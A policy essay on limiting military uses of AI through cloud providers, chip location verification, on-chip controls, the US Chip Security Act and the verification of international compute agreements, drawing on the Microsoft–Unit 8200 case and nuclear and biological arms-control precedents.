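Know-your-customer (KYC) rules would have added little in the best-known case of a cloud company limiting a military use, because Microsoft knew who its customer was. In August 2025 *The Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Much of the material was in the Netherlands. The journalists relied on leaked documents and interviews with people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence.

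An earlier Microsoft review, published in May 2025, had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used the company's technology to harm people in Gaza, but Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. After the August report it hired outside lawyers for a second review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft based this finding on its own financial records, internal documents and messages, and said it had not read the ministry's data.

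Microsoft then disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit within the ministry. It cited its terms of service, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Its other work for the ministry, including cybersecurity, continued.

The customer had probably moved most of the material by then. *The Guardian* reported that as much as 8,000 terabytes left the Dutch data centre within days of the August article, and that Unit 8200 planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Moving that much data is technically easy and would take about two days over a single 400-gigabit link. But rebuilding software that depends on one company's AI services can take much longer, and a customer that needed thousands of scarce GPUs might not find them elsewhere at short notice.

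Microsoft's decision therefore deprived the unit of some services and some time, but there is no public evidence that it ended the surveillance. Microsoft was able to confirm a serious breach of the terms from ordinary business records, but it examined them closely only after journalists had told it where to look.

The nearest comparison in 2026 involves a model developer, Anthropic, which in February refused to let the US Department of Defense use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted permission to use them for any lawful purpose. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic went to court. Within hours of the president's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the department's classified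 networks and said the agreement contained similar limits.

The Pentagon gave itself six months to phase out Claude, which suggests that replacing a model in working military systems is harder than moving stored files. But both customers were large enough to find another supplier quickly. A limit is much weaker when only one supplier imposes it than when all suppliers do, and Anthropic's case shows that a government can also punish the supplier.

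### Measuring a chip's location by signal delay

A cloud company's records cannot help if somebody has smuggled the chips out of its building. Location checks are meant to detect this by measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
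3. The landmark checks the signature and measures the time between question and answer.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so the round-trip time gives an upper bound on the distance:

maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a landmark server in Singapore tests a chip that should be across the border in Malaysia, a reply after 3 milliseconds places the chip within 300 km. The chip cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A 30-millisecond reply only places the chip within 3,000 km, so it could be in either Malaysia or Shenzhen. Busy networks and indirect cables can cause such a delay, so a slow reply is only a reason to test again or send an inspector.

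An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its answer, but cannot make it look closer than the speed of the signal allows. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would assume from the 3-millisecond round trip that the chip could be up to 450 km away, which still excludes Shenzhen.

GPS is more precise than the delay method, but its signals are weak inside buildings and easier to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a think-tank proposal, argues that the delay method is precise enough for export controls. The taxonomy cites an estimate that a few dozen landmarks would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has secure hardware that could sign the answers.

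In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how he and two colleagues compared ways to detect diverted AI chips. They assessed whether in-person, postal and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only in-person inspections and signal-delay checks met all four criteria. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million combinations of conditions, and in-person inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks. They still recommend in-person inspections for following up suspicious results.

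Early warning may be the main benefit of location verification. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* recounts a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months. A monthly location check might have flagged the first chips while the company was still shipping the rest. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the Bureau of Industry and Security has too few resources to trace such shipments by hand.

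Somebody with physical access to the chip might extract its key, which would let another device answer the check in its place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel instead propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware. They re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests.

A chip's location also doesn't identify its user. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or a cluster controlled by an intermediary with Chinese ties. Both would pass the location test, so a regulator would still need know-your-customer (KYC) checks. A military data centre that is cut off from the internet also cannot respond to a landmark server.

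### Signed usage records and licences that expire

A chip could also count its operations and sign the total with its key. A regulator would add up the totals from thousands of chips and compare the sum with the developer's report. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and traffic between chips, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's low-level software. These counters could support reporting by cooperative companies but would provide weak evidence against a dishonest one.

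Engineers have proposed two stronger designs. One spreads up to 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each with 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. The other design puts the AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything entering and leaving. If someone opened the enclosure, the second processor would erase its keys. Nobody has measured how much this monitoring would slow the AI chip.

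Even an accurate count of operations does not show what the chips were used for. A total of 10^26 could come from training one frontier model or hundreds of small ones. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit has proposed that chips regularly record a fingerprint of the model's weights during training, so that an inspector could later rerun part of the training and check whether the result matched the fingerprint.

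Expiring licences would go further and restrict what the chip can do. The owner would need a new signed licence every few weeks, or after a set number of operations. For an H100, an allowance of 2.6 × 10^21 operations would last 30 days at its 16-bit peak and 75 days at 40% of that rate. In one design, a chip without a valid licence runs at 1% of its normal speed. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, but the difficulty is securing the lock against a government that owns the chip and has good laboratories.

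| Mechanism | Rating in the 2026 taxonomy | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | Deployable now | Each company sees only its own customers |
| Closing a customer's account | Deployable now | The customer can go elsewhere |
| KYC checks | Near-term | Companies would have to coordinate |
| Location by signal delay | Near-term | Stolen keys and offline chips |
| Signed usage records | Needs research and development | No tamper-resistant prototype |
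| Licences that expire | Needs research and development | Other states may refuse a foreign off switch |
| Limits on links between chips | Speculative | Training methods that need less traffic |

The taxonomy cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip controls. Another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. If the companies started in January 2027, these controls would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. By then China may make more of its own chips, and American law could not easily require these features in them.

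Limits on the links between chips are the least certain option. One proposal would cap traffic outside an approved group of chips at 1 GB/s. The 28 GB gradient exchange described earlier for a vision model would then take 28 seconds per step instead of 0.56. But companies have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections by exchanging data less often. A cap would also slow legitimate simulations.

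### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The US Congress is close to requiring some of the simpler measures. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips.

In June, Representative Bill Huizenga (2026) proposed a slower, more flexible version for the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The department would study the options and report to Congress within 210 days, then issue a final rule within a year. It could accept site audits, statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, signal-delay checks, or another method that gives significant confidence. It could also keep a register of exported chips with their locations and users.

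The June version of the bill is mainly about smuggling. It applies to GPUs and similar products for data centres abroad, and leaves out CPUs, chips inside the United States and chips for other uses, such as drones. It does not direct the department to require new hardware or a kill switch. Stronger mechanisms could follow a further study, but if the bill became law in December 2026 and officials used all the time allowed, companies might not have to adopt them until the end of 2030.

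In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, criticises the Act's long deadlines and its reliance on "periodic" audits. An owner who knows the date of an audit can move chips in or out beforehand, so audits work better at short notice. Rehman was writing about a committee version from March, but the June version also refers to periodic audits.

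The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defence bill on 8 December. The next day, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version included the Chip Security Act and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. The Act was therefore likely to become law. Support had grown after a Senate hearing on whether Nvidia had complied with export controls.

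In December 2025 Nvidia announced its own software, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and can indicate which country the chips are in. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in November that Nvidia would require location verification from non-US neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The tool covered 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. If each GPU were as powerful as an H100, these GPUs would make up about 0.5% of the compute that Epoch AI estimates manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025.

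The same report put the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best. This is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not to reliably tell which side of the border between Singapore and Malaysia it is on.

Industry statements about feasibility conflict. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's own requirement for neoclouds makes Foster's account easier to believe, at least for simple location checks.

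### Objections and replies

Any feature that lets an outsider query or control a chip could give an attacker a way in. Nvidia's slogan against such features is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, a group campaigning for the bill of that name, says the bill explicitly forbids them. But the wording it quotes says only that the Act does not direct officials to require a kill switch or anything else that hinders the chip, which is weaker than a ban.

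The risk of building enforcement into chips depends heavily on the mechanism. A chip can reveal its identity and rough location by signing a random number, and a fault in the software that does this need not affect the chip's calculations. It is far more dangerous to make chips stop working without a valid licence, because a stolen signing key or a failed licence server could shut down computers in hospitals as well as those used by smugglers.

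Foreign customers may also distrust chips that report to a company or government in the United States. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks whether global trust in American technology would survive such controls. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing calls by American politicians for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The episode is some evidence of distrust, but it is weaker evidence about buyers in Brazil or Malaysia because China had its own reasons to favour domestic chips.

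CAIS Action Fund argues that location checks would increase exports, because officials could approve more sales if they could detect diversion. Huizenga's version calls for the department to recommend looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms, but it doesn't oblige the government to loosen them. A Malaysian cloud company that now needs a licence for every large order might benefit from reporting its chips' locations if the rules were loosened in return.

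Armed forces have the most to lose from an off switch. An ally that ran its air defences on licensed American chips would need the US government's approval to keep them working, perhaps during a war in which the two governments disagreed. The taxonomy treats this political problem as more serious than the technical ones. Some engineers propose requiring several governments to agree before anyone can refuse a licence, but nobody has worked out in detail which governments these would be or what would happen if one did not reply. Signal-delay checks raise a smaller version of the same problem, since few armies would want to reveal their computers' location to a foreign landmark server.

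Armed forces can avoid dependence on a cloud company by buying their own machines. A few hundred H100s would be enough for the classified language model described earlier, and using an open model would also remove the model developer's control. The hardware supplier would have influence only through the sale, repairs and upgrades. Cloud and chip checks are therefore likely to limit a major military power with its own data centres far less than companies and smaller forces that rent compute.

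## Checking limits on military AI between states

Cloud companies and export rules do little to limit a rival that already owns its data centres. To limit such a rival, a government would need an agreement with it and a way to check that both sides complied. No treaty limits the computing power that states use for military AI, but researchers have worked out how inspectors might verify compliance with one. Their designs suit training runs that occupy thousands of chips for months. They work less well at military bases, and hardly at all for the small models inside weapons.

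### What an agreement could limit

An agreement could limit the number of chips a state holds, the speed of a cluster, the size of a training run, or what a data centre does. Inspectors would have to observe something different for each:

| Limit | What inspectors have to observe | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips held | Chips leaving factories and chips at declared sites | Old chips that nobody declared |
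| Speed of a cluster | Number of chips and the links between them | Joining several small clusters |
| Size of a training run | How the chips spent their time | False or incomplete records |
| Uses of a data centre | Models, data and code | A forbidden job too small to notice |

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, favour a limit on training compute, because tests of a finished model can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. They would also cap chip production and keep a global register of chips. A panel of experts would lower the training limit when new models needed less compute to match older ones.

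Proposals to limit the computing power used in AI training differ by a factor of 1,000 on where to set the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals, including one that Koopmanschap co-wrote. Of the four that give figures, one would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, one above 10^25 and two above 10^27. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, would be just under the highest limit and 940 times over the lowest.

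The strictest proposal also requires monitoring for clusters as small as 16 H100s. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, 16 H100s would take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only 18 days to reach 10^22, the threshold at which monitoring of training begins under the same proposal.

Whatever the limit, inspectors face much the same task. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, adapted a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and arrived at four questions:

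- Did the declared training and inference happen as described?
- Do the declared models, data and code follow the rules?
- Did the declared data centres do any other large jobs?
- Are there large clusters that nobody declared?

A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check, so inspectors cannot make up for one bad check with three good ones.

Suppose two states agree not to train any model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and one of them declares a data centre with 50,000 H100s. Over 90 days, the chips provide 108 million chip-hours. A forbidden run would need 28 million chip-hours at the chips' 16-bit peak, so to rule one out, inspectors must account for at least 80 million hours of other work. With 8-bit arithmetic, the run would need only 14 million, and inspectors would have to account for 94 million. A measurement error of 20% would leave nearly 22 million hours in doubt, enough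 to hide the 8-bit run.

Honest records can also understate how much computing a run used. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared at 10^25 FLOP may have taken 1.5 × 10^25. A state could also hide other work by claiming repeats that never happened.

### Six layers of checks

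Baker and colleagues propose six sets of checks, which they call layers. In principle, any one layer could be enough to answer all four questions, so the others would serve as backup.

| Layer | What it measures | What stays secret | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of the models, data and code that chips ran | Everything except the result of an agreed test | Needs research, and perhaps new chips |
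| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | The same, if both states trust the device that analyses the samples | Needs research; the best versions need new network hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Models and data, if analysis takes place on a jointly guarded cluster | Needs research, but can be added to existing chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff report | Subjects outside an agreed list | Possible at short notice |
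| Interviews with staff | Contradictions and admissions | Subjects outside an agreed list | Possible at short notice |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, human sources and hacked files | Only what the other state manages to protect | Already in use |

Inspectors would use physical sensors and also rerun parts of the declared training, as in Yonadav Shavit's proposal. The host state would save copies of the model at intervals, together with the data and code, and inspectors would rerun randomly chosen intervals. A dishonest host might invent records that pass this check, and researchers are still working on ways to detect them.

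The repeat computations would run on a cluster that both states guard. The inspecting state would supply and operate the computers, while the host would control the space around them, block radio signals and check people as they left. The cluster could receive the host's model but would output only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail".

Chips that record their own work would give inspectors the most complete information, but chip security has a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high official certification. If existing AI chips proved insecure, states might have to replace them. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about five times as much AI compute as 4 million H100s provide.

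Taps and sensors avoid much of this problem because engineers can design them for security alone. However, they measure a chip from outside, which gives only indirect evidence of its work, and they cannot detect an undeclared cluster. Both layers therefore need a system for tracking chips from the factory onwards.

Checks that rely on people need little new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 95%. With 30 people, it would be 26%. A state running a secret military project would probably choose a few loyal staff and watch them closely, which would lower the chance further. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to reduce the number of people needed for such projects.

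### What could be ready soon

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long individual mechanisms would take to design and put in place. They call their estimates quick and low-confidence, and they assume that the major powers are as committed as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

| Mechanism | What inspectors measure | What stays secret | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and site inspections | Number, identity and location of chips | Code and models | Under 1 year |
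| Limits on links between groups of chips | Cables and network equipment | Code and models | Under 1 year |
| Power and traffic signatures | Differences from an approved pattern | Code, except when inspectors set the pattern | Under 2 years |
| Repeating parts of declared jobs | Whether the results match | Nearly everything, if the shared site is secure | 1–5 years |
| Security processor beside each AI chip | Memory, operations and connections | Everything except the answer to an agreed question | 2–5 years |
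| Inspections of military factories | Signs of powerful new weapons | Depends on what inspectors may see | 2–4 years |

Limits on the links between chips look the most useful in the near term. A data centre would divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow ones between groups. A group that generates 100,000 tokens a second needs to send only about 0.4 megabytes of text per second. If its outside link carried 1 megabyte per second, exchanging gradients for a model with 7 billion parameters would take nearly eight hours per training step. The groups could therefore run models to answer questions but could hardly train a large model together.

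This version uses ordinary network equipment, cameras and inspections, so it could be introduced much sooner than limits built into the chips. But training methods that exchange data less often would weaken it. It would also interfere with permitted military work, because video needs far more capacity than text, and an air force that analyses drone footage would have good reason to demand an exemption.

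Inspectors who could read all the code on a cluster would need no special hardware, but few governments would show a rival the code of their best models. As a compromise, inspectors could read the code once, record how much power an approved job draws (its power signature), and later check only the power. They would have to read the code again whenever the job changed substantially.

Scher and Thiergart also consider an agreement to train models to behave in certain ways, such as refusing to carry out a military first strike. They estimate this would take "1–100? years". Current models are too easy to trick into breaking their rules, and more capable ones may be harder to train reliably.

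### Finding undeclared data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if the compute limit had to be lowered, verification would fail first at undeclared sites, because smaller sites are harder to find. Inspectors at a declared site can cut the power as a last resort, and the chip supply chain is concentrated enough to watch.

The following table combines their description of such sites with the time each would need for training, at 40% of the chips' 16-bit peak:

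| H100s | Power | What a satellite might show | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling equipment on a small building | 3 days | 29 days | 292 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Coolers like those on a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 292 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 292 days | 8 years | 80 years |

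In one test, a program that identified data centres found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would therefore be very hard to enforce with satellites, because a site of 1,000 chips could look like a hospital and exceed the limit in a month. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would be more practical, since the same site would need eight years to exceed it.

These estimates assume nobody is trying to hide the site. A state could put its chips underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, and the largest of these could reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. They estimate around a million chips worldwide have no traceable owner.

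The search would matter most at the start of an agreement. If inspectors then tracked every new chip, a hidden cluster could not easily grow. But Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's tracking, and each government would have reasons to leave some military chips off the list.

### What happens at military sites

Scher and Thiergart recommend that states build AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities. Inspectors counting chips on a base might learn other secrets, so the host would probably keep them out. Scher and Thiergart estimate that separating the sites would take one to two years. They also recommend keeping AI chips apart from other computers, so that inspectors can measure a whole building's power use or shut it down without affecting unrelated work.

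Separation makes the open sites easier to inspect, but armed forces would still need computers on their bases. The language model described earlier for 10,000 analysts would need 175 to 700 H100s on a classified network. Analysing the video from one wide-area camera takes about 128 H100s. Warships and command posts also need their own computers, because their links to a distant data centre may fail.

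Weapons laboratories are a larger gap in an agreement on AI data centres. The United States could exclude El Capitan by describing it as a simulation machine, even though it could perform 10^26 operations in about 69 days at the speed it reached on the HPL-MxP benchmark. A laboratory can also move an open machine to a classified network, as Los Alamos did with Venado.

An agreement could instead allow each state a fixed number of chips in closed sites. Under the START treaty on nuclear weapons, inspectors watched the perimeter and gates of certain missile factories without seeing everything inside. Scher and Thiergart suggest similar monitoring for data centres. At a military base, inspectors could count the AI chips going in and out.

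The allowance would need an overall limit as well as a limit for each base. Twenty bases with 700 H100s each would hold 14,000 in total. If fast cables connected the bases, the chips could together perform 10^26 FLOP in about seven months. Guards at the gates would not see those cables, or any chips already inside when monitoring began.

Gate checks would reveal even less about how an army used its chips. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 100 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, which fits on a memory stick. An army could train it at an open site under full inspection, carry it onto a base and adapt it there to choose targets. Inspectors could verify the training run correctly without learning anything about the military use.

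States might also fear that a rival would use a list of their data centres to choose targets. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union faced the same risk with their nuclear bases and still told each other where the bases were. Given that precedent, it is easier to imagine states declaring where their chips are than letting a rival see what the chips are doing.

### Nuclear and biological comparisons

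Nuclear inspectors can often settle a question with a physical measurement, but nothing comparable can show whether an AI system will behave dangerously in a crisis. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how experts built equipment that distinguished the two by the neutrons from their warheads, and specialists on both sides could check the result.

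The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no formal verification regime. Fujimoto and Benz say this is because the work involves companies as well as governments, laboratories in many countries have the necessary skills, and most of the research has peaceful uses. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify, since software is intangible and changes quickly.

Compute has some features of each:

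| Feature | Closer comparison | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Nuclear | Inspectors can count them, and few factories make them |
| Large data centres | Nuclear | They need a lot of power and cooling |
| Small clusters | Biological | They look like ordinary equipment in ordinary buildings |
| Trained models | Biological | One copy is enough to make more |
| Purpose of the work | Biological | The same computation can help a hospital or an army |

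The nuclear comparison has limits even for chips. Unlike nuclear material, a stolen chip emits no radiation that would help inspectors find it, and Scher and Thiergart expect lost chips to be difficult to recover.

A compute limit would also go out of date much faster than a limit on plutonium. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and better engineering lowers such figures only slowly. By contrast, if the compute needed for a given performance kept halving about every eight months, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.6 × 10^23 within four years to cover the same abilities. A cluster of 256 H100s could do that much training in 18 days, and inspectors would be unlikely to find the cluster from outside.

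Baker and colleagues accept that verification cannot permanently stop a given AI ability from spreading, but they think it could let governments study the newest models and prepare defences before others catch up. This aim is more modest than the usual aims of nuclear arms control, but it suits AI better.

Good measurements do not guarantee an agreement. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026 although inspectors had decades of experience with such treaties. Fujimoto and Benz report the objection that openness can reveal weaknesses to an enemy. It is especially strong for military AI, because the code an inspector most needs to see may also show how to defeat the system.

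### Compute limits for military AI alone

Fujimoto and Benz propose applying compute limits only to military AI. Limits on all advanced AI might slow innovation, invade privacy and concentrate power. A narrower agreement could avoid restricting companies and scientists. They want participating states to build a shared, tamper-resistant system to monitor the compute used to develop military AI. The proposal rests on their untested hypothesis that compute and risk are more closely linked in military systems.

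One definition of military AI covers systems that a state's military institutions develop, operate or use. This is fairly clear for a computer that a defence ministry owns, but much less clear for a company's model that serves both hospitals and an air force. If an agreement between states counted only training that the military paid for, an army could use a model of any size by buying it from a company. If it counted the training of every model an army used, it would cover most frontier models, and the limits would no longer be purely military.

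Inspectors can learn little from the computation about whether a model is military, because training on pictures of tanks involves the same operations, power and network traffic as training on pictures of tractors. They would have to examine the data, which a defence ministry would want to protect more than almost anything else. Even then, a model trained to find vehicles in satellite pictures could count lorries for a logistics company or select targets for an army.

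Baker and colleagues consider a rule of this kind, which would restrict frontier models specialised for military purposes by limiting their training data, including data on weapons. Their methods might verify compliance for 90% of a model's data, but not necessarily for all of it. A small final stage of training could specialise the model for military use with too little compute to be detected. They also warn that small models may be enough for many narrow military tasks.

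A compute limit would probably miss even a large fleet of drones. The small vision model described earlier needs about 10 trillion operations per second, so the computers in 10,000 drones running it would together perform 10^17 operations per second, about as many as 50 H100s at their 8-bit peak. A limit strict enough to affect those drones would also leave the army without a classified language model for its analysts, so defence ministries would be unlikely to accept it.

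A limit on military computing power could be more effective against systems that need a lot of it in one place. It might restrict how many wide-area camera feeds an army could analyse at once, how many battle plans it could simulate, or how large a model it could train for itself. An agreement on these uses might be worthwhile if the experiments that Fujimoto and Benz propose showed that the uses became more dangerous with scale. The agreement would have to treat autonomous weapons separately, with rules on what the weapons may do and when a person must decide.

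### Where diplomacy stands

*Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a report from a Harvard study group, found no global agreement on military AI as of November 2025. It describes overlapping, non-binding frameworks, including the G20's 2019 principles and the G7's 2023 guidelines. The United States, Britain and India have each published principles for their armed forces. China had not formalised any, although it told the United Nations in 2022 that military AI should remain safe and under control. Mishra and colleagues expect governments that use similar words to apply them quite differently.

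Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that it may be too early for AI arms control. They discuss confidence-building measures as an earlier step, in which states share information about their research and military systems without accepting limits. These exchanges would need little verification, but a government could leave out whatever it most wanted to hide.

Talks on autonomous weapons have gone further. On 21 November 2026, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to draft a text. Governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

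Neither the reported terms of the Geneva decision nor the principles that Mishra and colleagues describe include a compute limit. Official compute figures appear instead in export rules and civilian AI laws. The nearest international example is the formula for computer speed that members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to use in their export controls. It affects which computers they export, but not how many they keep for their own armed forces.

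The Geneva talks therefore cover the weapons that compute limits would miss, but not the large data centres that researchers know best how to inspect. Governments could add data centres to the talks, but some of the most thorough checks would probably not be ready in time. The experts' text is due around the end of 2028, while Scher and Thiergart estimate that security processors would be ready between 2029 and 2032 if work began in January 2027. An agreement that started sooner would have to rely mainly on simpler measures, such as chip counts, site visits, limits on links, power signatures and interviews with staff.
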